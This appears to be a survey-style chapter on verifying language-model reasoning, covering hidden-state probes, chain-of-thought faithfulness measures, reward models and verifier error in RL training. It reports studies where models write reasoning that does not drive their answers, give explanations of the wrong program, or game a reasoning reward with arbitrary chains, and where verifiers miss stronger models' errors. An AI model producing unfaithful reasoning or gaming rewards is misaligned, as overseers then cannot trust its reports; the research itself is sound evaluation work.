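A classifier can recognise a hard question it has never seen, so splitting the data by question isn't enough. If the goal is to choose between answers, the test has to compare right and wrong responses to the same question. This requires several responses per question and excludes questions whose responses are all right or all wrong. A researcher with one response per question can instead check whether the hidden states improve on a baseline that uses only the question. Bulut did this for 15 summary measures of the early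 part of a response, mostly from hidden states and output probabilities. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the uncertainty range for the change was -0.05 to +0.17. His test set had only 17 problems, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

Hidden-state probes should also be compared with baselines that use only length or position. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that hidden states encode the length of an agent's attempt almost perfectly. When they pooled the tasks, three simple measures of length beat the best hidden-state probe at every point they tested, by 0.03 to 0.09. Within a single task, the same measures did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50.

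Measuring progress as a percentage creates a subtler problem. The 25% mark of an attempt can be located only after the attempt has finished, so testing there gives the predictor information about the final length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure predictor and found that its AUROC fell from 0.63 at the 25% mark to 0.57 at a fixed number of turns that covered about the same amount of the attempt. Fixed positions are therefore the right choice for a verifier that has to act during generation. Percentages are legitimate for ranking finished responses, as PAIR does, but a length baseline would still help.

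### Can a probe find the step that went wrong?

A verifier that could locate the mistake would be more useful than one that only rejects the answer. In October 2026, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues tested whether hidden-state probes can do this on hard maths problems, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters (*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*).

They define the failing step by whether the model could still recover. They cut a wrong response off after various steps, let the model continue from each point between 4 and 16 times, and counted how many continuations reached the right answer. For each point they then took the best success rate there or at any later point. The failing step is the first one where this value drops to 0.1 or below. Here is a toy response with eight continuations per point:

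| Cut off after | Right continuations | Best from here on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| Step 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Step 2 | 0/8 | 2/8 |
| Step 3 | 2/8 | 2/8 |
| **Step 4** | 0/8 | **0/8** |
| Step 5 | 0/8 | 0/8 |

Step 4 is the failing step, rather than step 2, because the model could still reach the right answer after step 3. Some wrong responses have no failing step. In a "capability gap", the model almost never succeeds, even when it starts from the question alone. In a "near miss", it could still have succeeded from every point tested.

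An ordinary correctness probe detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand that only an advantage of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden states, and the probe's advantage was smaller than that for both models.

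The probe's mistakes also depended on the kind of failure. For the larger model, it gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the wrong responses with a failing step, an error that ruined the response for good, compared with 47% of near misses. This difference may not come from the hidden states themselves, because a second probe, trained mainly on the success rates of the continuations, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order.

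To locate the failing step, Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe directly on examples and gave it the complete response. They compared it with a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through the response. The rule works fairly well because failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. A guess counted as correct if it was within two steps of the failing step. On 2,289 test responses from the smaller model, the probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs, though averaging five probes beat the rule with one of two training settings. A different probe, tested on the larger model, did worse than the rule in all five runs.

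These results don't show that the information is missing from the hidden states. The stored states didn't always line up with the ends of the steps, and for about half of the responses the state meant for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy, because each success rate is estimated from only a handful of continuations. Subhnil and colleagues think the noise is the bigger problem, and the success of the averaged probes weakly supports this view.

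Searching directly for the failing step currently looks more promising than using a probe. Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that checks the success rate at every second step, then narrows down the interval where the rate collapses. It came within two steps of the failing step 80.4% of the time, using success rates at an average of 6.6 points per response. The simulation makes the search look better than it is, because it reused the continuations that had defined the failing step. Running the search on a new response would require generating dozens of continuations.

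## Does a readable signal show that the answer depends on the reasoning?

A probe with a high AUROC shows that hidden states contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information to answer or that the answer depends on the written reasoning. Testing either claim requires intervening on the reasoning or the hidden states.

Ananthula and Kumarappan trained language models so that an outside checker's verdict became easy to read from the hidden states of the reasoning. In one of their five experiments, the verdicts were almost perfectly readable, but the model's explanations described the wrong program.

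### Training the hidden states to carry a verdict

Each example contains a problem, a written rationale (the reasoning chain) and a short claim that a program can check. The problem might be a theorem with a proposed proof, and the claim might be that the proof is valid. A single linear layer, the consistency head, takes the average hidden state over the rationale and predicts the checker's verdict. The training loss is

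$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_{\text{claim}} L_{\text{claim}} + \lambda_{\text{cons}} L_{\text{cons}}$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, $L_{\text{claim}}$ penalises wrong claims in the experiments that use it, and $L_{\text{cons}}$ penalises wrong predictions by the head. The head never compares the rationale with the claim, so "consistency" has another meaning here.

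The paper then applies a ladder of tests:

1. Check whether the model's claim is right. The rationale may still be an afterthought.
2. Check whether the head predicts the verdict, which shows that the information is decodable.
3. Swap in text from another example and see whether the head's prediction changes with it.
4. Copy the rationale's hidden states from one run into another, which is called activation patching, and see whether the claim changes.
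5. Read what the model wrote.

These are the main results:

| Setting | What the checker decides | Test | With consistency loss | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | Which of 8 labels is right | Patching changes the claim | 73–89% | 31% |
| Lean proofs | Whether the proof is valid | Head follows a swapped rationale | 100% | 50% |
| Go positions | Black's chance of winning, in 10 bands | Head accuracy | 81.1% | 25.1% |
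| Code | 12 properties of a program | Head accuracy | 98.6% | 28.6% |
| FEVER | Whether evidence supports a statement | Head accuracy | 99.0% with the statement visible, 44.0% from evidence alone | 49.8% |

The last column may overstate the importance of the consistency loss. In the Go experiment, the baseline's head was untrained, so it would do badly however much information the hidden states contain. The code experiment has a better comparison, a head trained on random labels. It scored 56.2%, about twice the baseline in the table, presumably by learning which labels are common. A fairer test would train a new probe on the baseline model's frozen hidden states, but the paper doesn't report one.

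### What the swaps and patches show

The synthetic experiment provides the strongest causal evidence. Its model has only two transformer blocks and learned to write the right claim every time, even without the consistency loss. Ananthula and Kumarappan took the rationale's hidden states after the first block in one example and inserted them into a run on another. The model then wrote the first example's claim in 89% of 64 pairs when training had used a head on the rationale alone, compared with 31% without the consistency loss.

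So the loss can change how the claim is computed, at least in a tiny model. But the baseline's claim may depend on the rationale more than 31% suggests. The patch comes after the first block, by which time the position that produces the claim has already had one chance to read the original rationale. (Patching after the second block never changed the claim, but it couldn't have, because no later block reads the patched positions.)

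Ananthula and Kumarappan ran the Lean experiment on GPT-2, an old and small language model, using proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. They paired valid proofs with rationales that had the verdict "invalid", and invalid proofs with rationales that had the verdict "valid". A head trained on the rationale agreed with the rationale's verdict in all 200 cases and with the proof's actual validity in 1%. A head trained on the proof did the opposite. A rationale head therefore detects the verdict in the rationale, even when the proof contradicts it.

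This task was also easy, because the rationales used separate small pools of stock phrases for valid and invalid proofs, and the head only had to recognise the phrases. Yet the model with the perfect rationale head made little use of the verdict in its rationale. It made the right claim only 64% of the time, when guessing would score about 50%. Patching its rationale affected the head strongly but affected the claim no more than in a control model whose head had trained on the wrong part of the text.

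The Go result has a similar weakness. The head correctly predicted the band of winning chances from commentary on the position, with the chances supplied by KataGo, a strong Go program. But according to the paper's appendix, the commentary for this model came from templates that took KataGo's winning chance as one of their inputs. The head may largely have recovered a number that was used to generate the text.

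FEVER is a dataset of factual statements, each paired with evidence that supports it, refutes it or is not enough to decide either way. Ananthula and Kumarappan argue that a head with access to the statement scores 99% by taking shortcuts based on the statement's wording, and that the 44% from evidence alone is a more accurate measure. A simpler explanation for the 44% is that the evidence comes before the statement. GPT-2, which also scored about 44%, processes text from left to right, so its hidden states over the evidence can't contain anything about the statement.

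The shortcut explanation doesn't fit the 99% figure very well either, which comes from a small model trained from scratch. When the evidence changed but the statement stayed the same, its head switched to the new label 98% of the time, so it was apparently using the evidence. With pretrained GPT-2, the head switched only 34% of the time, which fits the shortcut explanation better.

### Right labels with the wrong explanation

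In the code experiment, the model reads a program, writes an explanation and labels properties such as running time and memory use. Given selection sort, it correctly labelled the running time as $O(n^2)$, meaning it grows with the square of the list's length. But its explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the time as $O(n)$. It described a Caesar cipher as a search for palindromes. Across the reviewed examples, the explanations gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options.

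The head can still succeed because the hidden states can carry information about the sorting program earlier in the text, even while the model writes "sum of a list".

Increasing the weight on the consistency loss from 1 to 10,000 left the prose unchanged. Its word overlap with the correct explanation stayed between 0.20 and 0.22 (out of 1). The consistency loss depends on hidden states, not on the model's choice of words, so it is equally low for a right explanation and a wrong one if the head can recover the labels from both. The loss also fell almost to zero within the first pass through the data, so the larger weight had hardly any gradient to multiply.

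Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the model on programs paired with explanations of *other* programs. The next-token loss therefore rewarded unrelated prose, which probably also explains why the running times were worse than guesses. Because of this training, the experiment does not measure how often models write unfaithful explanations when nobody trains them to. It does show that a head can score almost perfectly when the explanation is wrong, so a high score does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

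The paper also concludes that the gap doesn't depend on model scale, because pretrained GPT-2 and an untrained copy gave the same result. But both models have 124 million parameters. A larger model trained on matching explanations might behave differently.

### Measuring whether the chain is clear and whether it matters

Ananthula and Kumarappan did not use reinforcement learning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how RLVR affects a model's reasoning, using two measures that don't require hidden states.

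Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader can get an answer from the chain alone. Yu and colleagues delete the model's answer from the chain and ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the remaining steps, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Without the question, a reader can get an answer from "£30 plus £20 is £50, and the discount is £5" but not from "add the prices and subtract the discount", which leaves out the amounts.

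SR differs from consistency as CORA measures it. SR's formula compares GPT-4o-mini's two answers with each other, not with the model's own answer. If a chain argues clearly for A and the model then answers B, SR can still be 1.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the chain. Yu and colleagues cut the chain off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, make the model answer, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave:

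$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities. It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.2 during the first half of the chain and 0.9 afterwards. The divergence is 0.40 in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is 0.20. If the probability is 0.9 throughout, CIR is 0.

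CIR also depends on when the model settles on its answer. If the jump from 0.2 to 0.9 comes a tenth of the way through, CIR is only 0.04, although the opening steps mattered just as much. A model that solves a problem quickly and then checks its work can look like one that never needed the chain. This is probably common, because Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

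### What training does to the two measures

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles, algorithms and maths problems. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In an extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B learned to answer Futoshiki number puzzles with a reasoning chain whose only words were "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

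To check whether low scores meant that the chain was unnecessary, they trained the model again to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this model was about 5 points more accurate on average than the one trained with reasoning. On tasks where either measure was high, the model trained with reasoning was 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence for the measures because it tests the value of reasoning in a completely different way.

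RLVR doesn't always make reasoning less important. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. On ReasoningGym, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57), but their correlation with gains in CIR was only 0.17 and could easily be due to chance. RLVR may strengthen the reasoning when a task requires it and otherwise let the model skip it.

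Yu and colleagues took eight tasks where CIR and SR were near zero and fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger model, leaving out the final answers. Fine-tuning on 64 examples before RLVR raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 after RLVR alone.

Adding either SR or CIR to the correctness reward also generally raised both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its chain, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that removes restatements of the question, and the gains remained.

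Higher scores didn't always mean better reasoning, though. One task is to find how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. After training with the CIR reward, one chain contained dozens of apparently arbitrary numbers and ended with the answer 557. After training with the SR reward, another chain gave 10 swaps for each of the two possible patterns but ended with the answer −1.

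The CIR reward could encourage chains like the first one because, unlike SR, it doesn't remove the answer from the chain. If the chain ends with "The answer is: 557", the probability of 557 is low before that sentence and high after it, so CIR is high no matter where the number came from. The correctness reward discourages this on tasks the model can solve, but not when every response is wrong.

### Intervening on the hidden states of larger models

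Several studies have tried to use hidden states to change the answers of models with billions of parameters. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95, then tried to use its signal to correct those answers. Removing the probe's "error" direction during generation changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. Choosing among 12 responses by probe score gave 62% accuracy for the smaller model, compared with 75% for majority voting.

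They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but their evidence doesn't establish that it isn't causal. Their strongest test blended in hidden states from correct responses, which destroyed the output and reduced accuracy to zero in one setting. An intervention that breaks the model can't show whether the signal affects the answer. Using the signal to select responses also failed, but that doesn't test causation, and it fits the weak performance of other correctness probes when comparing responses to the same question.

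Other directions do affect the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from a hidden state taken before the chain of thought began.

According to the summary in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), the probes had an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, and pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction changed the answer in more than half of cases. Sometimes the model still wrote largely correct premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* cautions that part of the effect may come from biasing the final answer token directly rather than changing a decision the model had made earlier.

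An intervention on a model's hidden state can also change the next name it writes without changing its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied puzzles in which the model names several candidates before choosing one. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, one probe identified the name it was about to write 96.6% of the time. A second probe on the same hidden states identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. Replacing the hidden state with one from just before a different candidate changed the next name in 70% of cases but the final answer in only 0.5%.

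A probe that seems to read the model's decision may therefore be reading its next word. But with Qwen3-8B on exam questions, Han and colleagues found the final answer easier to read than the next option. They treat the replacement experiment as exploratory. Their planned intervention failed its check because it changed none of 400 answers, even when they applied it at the answer itself.

Hidden states can also contain a solution that the written chain misses. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied hidden states from a chain into a prompt that asked the same model for an immediate answer. On average, 17% of the states from Llama-3.1-8B and 28% from Qwen2.5-7B produced the right answer, including some states from chains that had ended in a wrong answer. This doesn't show that the model was using those states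 to reach the right answer in the original chain.

### Which test supports which claim

| Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A probe or head predicts the verdict | The hidden states contain the information | Whether the model uses it |
| Swapping text changes the head's prediction | The head depends on that text | Whether the answer does |
| A reader reaches the same answer with and without the question (SR) | The chain is clear enough to follow alone | Whether the model gave that answer, and whether it is right |
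| Cutting the chain short changes the answer's probability (CIR) | The answer depends on the missing text | Whether the text describes how the model found the answer |
| Patching hidden states changes the answer | Those states can influence the answer | Whether the written words match what the states contain |

Information that a particular probe can't read may still affect what a model does. Subhnil and colleagues cite a study that used three kinds of probe to look for the answer in the hidden states, across 72 combinations of model and task. In five combinations all three kinds failed, yet vectors taken from the model could still steer its output.

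Tests of whether an answer depends on the reasoning can also mislead. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, but blocking access to the reasoning chain changed Qwen3-8B's answer probabilities less. A measure based on this effect, closely related to CIR, would have ranked the model that acknowledged the hint more often as less faithful.

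Similar-sounding measures can be nearly uncorrelated. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measured how often a model settles on its answer by the midpoint of the chain, and how closely the moment it settles matches the point where the text reaches the answer. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between the two measures was 0.048.

Reading the chain doesn't reliably reveal which steps mattered either. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model 50 times from each step and measured how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, two steps mentioned a possible earlier mistake. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the text identified important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell far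 short of the limit set by measurement noise. A judge trained for the task came close to that limit on wrong responses but stayed well below it on right ones. A text classifier may therefore detect that a chain supports an answer without being able to identify which steps, if any, produced it.

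## Why can a consistent answer still be wrong?

A verifier can judge consistency perfectly and still be a poor judge of correctness, because it checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, not whether the reasoning reaches the right conclusion. In the earlier example of the discounted coat, the reasoning fully supported £48, but the right answer was £50.

How poor depends on the inconsistent answers too. J is above zero only when consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones.

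### Counting the four combinations

Cao and colleagues counted the four combinations for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVision as well as PuzzleVQA, both after ordinary GRPO and after CORA. The table gives percentages of all responses and the resulting J, with the earlier PuzzleVQA figures in the first row:

| Benchmark and training | Consistent and correct | Consistent but wrong | Inconsistent but correct | Inconsistent and wrong | J |
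| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PuzzleVQA, ordinary GRPO | 62.55 | 20.95 | 12.90 | 3.60 | −0.02 |
| PuzzleVQA, CORA | 73.55 | 22.65 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| MathVision, ordinary GRPO | 9.08 | 30.20 | 1.48 | 59.24 | 0.52 |
| MathVision, CORA | 15.46 | 53.75 | 1.02 | 29.77 | 0.29 |

On PuzzleVQA after ordinary GRPO, 74.9% of the consistent answers were right (62.55/83.50), compared with 78.2% of the inconsistent ones (12.90/16.50). Keeping only the consistent answers would have lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 74.9%. After CORA, 96% of responses were consistent, so a consistency check would have rejected only about 4%. On CVBench, the spatial benchmark, the counts for CORA give a J of only 0.05.

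On MathVision, consistency looks much more informative. After ordinary GRPO, the false negative rate was 14% (1.48/10.56) and the false positive rate was 34% (30.20/89.44), so J was 0.52. Yet 77% of the consistent answers were wrong, because the model answered only about one question in ten correctly. Unlike J, the chance that a consistent answer is right depends on how often the model is right overall.

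CORA cut the false negative rate to 6% but raised the false positive rate to 64%, so J fell to 0.29. Consistent but wrong responses rose by 23.6 points, from 30.2% to 53.8% of all responses, while consistent and correct responses rose by 6.4 points.

The MathVision counts don't match the paper's main results, though, and the mismatch matters for J. The table above implies that 60.7% of responses were inconsistent after ordinary GRPO and 30.8% after CORA, but the main results give 15.8% and 8.3%. The main results leave out responses with no readable reasoning or answer, and the four-way count probably treats them as inconsistent. (Maths responses had a limit of 512 tokens during training, so some may simply have run out of space.)

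If so, most of the inconsistent and wrong responses never reached a readable answer. If the figures matched the main results, that group would make up 5.9% of responses after ordinary GRPO, instead of 59.2%. The false positive rate would then be 84% (30.20/36.09) and J would be about 0.02. With the same correction, J would be about 0.03 for CORA. The 0.52 may therefore mostly reflect the fact that unfinished responses are wrong, which can be detected without a consistency classifier.

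In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning becomes consistent with the answer without better evidence. The question asks whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. After ordinary GRPO, the model wrote that the cone looked smaller and that the trailer stood further back. It concluded that the trailer was closer, but then correctly answered "traffic cone". After CORA, it made the same two observations and concluded that the cone was closer. The reasoning now supports the answer, but the observations did not determine the conclusion in either response. Because the model can reach opposite conclusions from the same observations, it can also produce consistent reasoning for a wrong answer.

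### Reward models that can do without the question

Unlike a consistency classifier, a reward model trained on correctness labels is meant to judge correctness, but it may learn to do so largely from how coherent the reasoning is. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that current reward models for maths work this way.

The researchers tested four open reward models. Three are process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and the fourth scores the solution as a whole. Each model scored a set of solutions, then scored them again after the researchers altered the input. In some tests they removed the question, half of the steps, or everything except the final answer. In others they replaced the question with a different one or changed its numbers.

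With the smallest reward model, removing the question generally changed the scores least. Among the tests that removed something, keeping only the final answer changed them most. Changing the numbers in the question also had a large effect, especially on school maths problems.

They then used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. The table shows average accuracy in percent over four maths benchmarks. The Skywork models chose among 16 answers from a 7-billion-parameter maths model, and the Llama models chose among 8 answers from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model:

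| What the reward model received | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama, whole solution | Llama, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of the steps missing | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
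| Solution with a different question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

When the question was removed from their input, the reward models kept 71% to 93% of the gain from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess coherence and that understanding the problem matters less than people assume.

The results are striking, but I think they support a narrower conclusion.

A solution often restates the facts in its question. For example, "Maya has 12 eggs and uses 5, so she has 7 left" contains everything a grader needs, so removing the question takes away little information. A stricter test would also delete the restated facts from the solution.

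The other changes suggest that these models do use the question when it is provided. If the question's numbers change, the old solution no longer answers it, and a good verifier should change its score. When the question was replaced with a different one, the answers chosen by the Llama models were worse than those obtained without selection. For the Llama model that scores whole solutions, removing the question lowered performance by 3 points, as much as removing the first half of the steps.

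Best-of-N is also a weak test of whether a verifier checks reasoning. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that a process reward model can score well on it by accepting right answers with flawed steps. The Skywork models' scores also had little room to fall, since selection had added only 2 to 3 points.

The experiment shows that these models can do much of their ranking from the solution alone. A verifier that works this way would miss a solution that misreads the question but makes no further mistakes, though none of the tests isolates that case.

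*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) paired solutions with unrelated questions and scored them with two process reward models, with mixed results. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model typically lowered its score by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B barely changed its score, so it would rate a good solution highly even if it solved the wrong problem. This may be because the model was trained to find the first wrong step, and each step of such a solution can be correct on its own.

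Tiwari and colleagues also inserted false assumptions into the reasoning. The Qwen model gave some of these solutions the lowest possible score but barely changed its scores for many others, and Skywork's penalties were weaker overall. Rewording a solution hardly changed either model's scores. Therefore, only some reward models are insensitive to the question.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found evidence that responses carry information about their prompts, although they studied helpfulness rather than maths. They replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction and rescored the responses. Scores still clustered by original prompt for every reward model and judge they tested, but the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Best-of-N can't reveal a loss like this because it only compares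 responses to the same question.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

Like consistency within a response, consistency across samples doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied "self-consistent errors", in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They took the model's most likely answer to a factual question and sampled 15 more. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if an NLI model classified all 16 answers as having the same meaning.

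Among Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models grow, any method that relies on disagreement between samples misses a larger share of their remaining mistakes.

Tan and colleagues then compared how well several methods separate each kind of error from right answers. These are AUROCs averaged over four models and two datasets:

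| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Variation in meaning across samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Same, with a second model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
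| Same, with a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition. Self-consistent errors have no variation across samples, while some right answers do, so a method that trusts agreement ranks these errors above many right answers. The drop for probes is more informative, because nothing in the definition requires it. Even so, 0.81 is well above chance. (These scores compare answers to different questions, so part of them may again reflect how hard the questions are.)

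The remedy in the last row of each pair gives the question and answer to a second language model, trains another probe on its hidden states, and takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The idea is that different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. However, the Llama model is five times larger, so it would probably make fewer of these mistakes even if the two models had similar weaknesses.

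Comparing different second models helps separate the two explanations. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.813, but averaging the two gave 0.845, so a weaker model can add new information. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the AUROC rose to 0.869. The best weighting then gave the original model's probe no weight, so the gain came from the second model's better probe rather than from combining the two.

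Adding more models to a panel of judges probably has limited value. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites a study in which the mistakes of nine leading AI judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

Gupta and Joshi also report that a verifier without reference answers rejects fewer wrong answers as the model it checks gets stronger. The share it rejects, called the true negative rate (one minus the false positive rate), falls from 0.68 to 0.17. The figures come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models judged one another's solutions. Each verifier wrote out its own reasoning about a solution before giving a verdict.

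As a verifier of maths solutions, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every right solution from Qwen3-32B, its J for that model could not exceed 0.17.

The comparison is between two different models rather than early and late versions of one model in training. The survey uses it to suggest that verifiers may get worse during reinforcement learning, but acknowledges that the evidence comes from outside training.

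The model's strength may not explain the whole fall. The verifier belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B but not Llama-3.1-8B, and Zhou and colleagues mention other work in which verification across families was particularly effective. Faulty answer keys could also contribute. If the key is wrong, a strong model's correct answer counts as a mistake, and the verifier is right to accept it. The researchers measured true negative rates on problems where every model gave at least one wrong answer, which would include many problems with a faulty key. Strength very likely still matters, because the trend held in maths, general knowledge and language reasoning, and for nearly all the verifiers.

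Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which the verifier can detect. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason coherently to a wrong answer. To check this beyond a few examples, they had a language model look for surface errors in the solutions, and it found fewer in those from stronger models. If this explanation is right, consistency becomes a weaker sign of correctness as models improve, because more of their wrong answers are consistent.

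These verifiers check consistency, but they also often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so their own mistakes can lead them to reject correct solutions. On hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it wrongly rejected a solution.

Newer models show a similar pattern on harder maths. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the steps of one another's solutions. All three identified errors more easily in solutions from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled most steps as correct and could not identify the two stronger models' errors.

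Repeating the same check may not help. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of a false acceptance as varying from one mistake to another. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and on a single check the verifier accepts all the right ones and a quarter of the wrong ones. If every wrong answer has an independent 25% chance of passing each check, three checks leave fewer than one wrong answer on average. But if 10 of the wrong answers always pass and the other 30 never do, those 10 remain after any number of checks, and only 86% of the accepted answers are right. The paper therefore recommends measuring a verifier on the mistakes of the model it will check, since a verifier that catches random errors well may miss the ones that model tends to make.

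### Where consistency does help

A consistency check is most useful when the reasoning is usually right and the model slips at the end. In Huang and colleagues' results on MMVU, for example, most mismatches were correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Rejecting all the mismatches would remove about seven wrong answers for every right one. Replacing each answer with the conclusion of its reasoning would work even better, in principle raising accuracy by about 16 points. The same replacement would lower accuracy for the models that Cao and colleagues studied, because when the two disagreed, the models' answers were right more often than their reasoning.

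Consistency is also more informative when a problem states all the facts and sound steps usually lead to the truth, as in arithmetic. A visual puzzle is less suitable, because a model can misread the picture and then reason perfectly well. The best-of-N results without the question offer some support. Using only the text of the solutions, the Llama model that scores whole solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems from 54.0% to 68.6%, but on the much harder OlympiadBench only from 7.7% to 9.6%. (The 1-billion-parameter model rarely solves olympiad problems, so there were also fewer right answers to choose.)

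Weaker models benefit more from verification in general, because their mistakes are easier to detect. On fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. For the strongest models in the same experiments, GPT-4o removed few wrong answers, and replacing it with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B made little difference.

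## How much verifier error can training tolerate?

A verifier that often picks the wrong answer from a set of candidates may still work as a reward, because training adds up the rewards of thousands of responses and random errors partly cancel. Most of the theory covers verifiers that accept every right answer with one fixed probability and every wrong answer with another, whatever else the response contains.

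### Why random errors partly cancel

Let $r^*$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the verifier gives. With a false positive rate of $\rho^+$ and a false negative rate of $\rho^-$, a wrong answer earns $\rho^+$ on average and a right answer earns $1-\rho^-$. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^* = \rho^+ + J r^*$$

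GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. If a share $p$ of the responses is right, that average is $\rho^+ + Jp$ in expectation, which leaves

$$J\,(r^* - p)$$

The constant $\rho^+$ disappears because every response receives it. The rest is the signal from a perfect verifier, multiplied by J. Here are three verifiers on a question that the model gets right half the time:

| | Perfect | Mildly noisy | Misleading |
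| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| False negative rate | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
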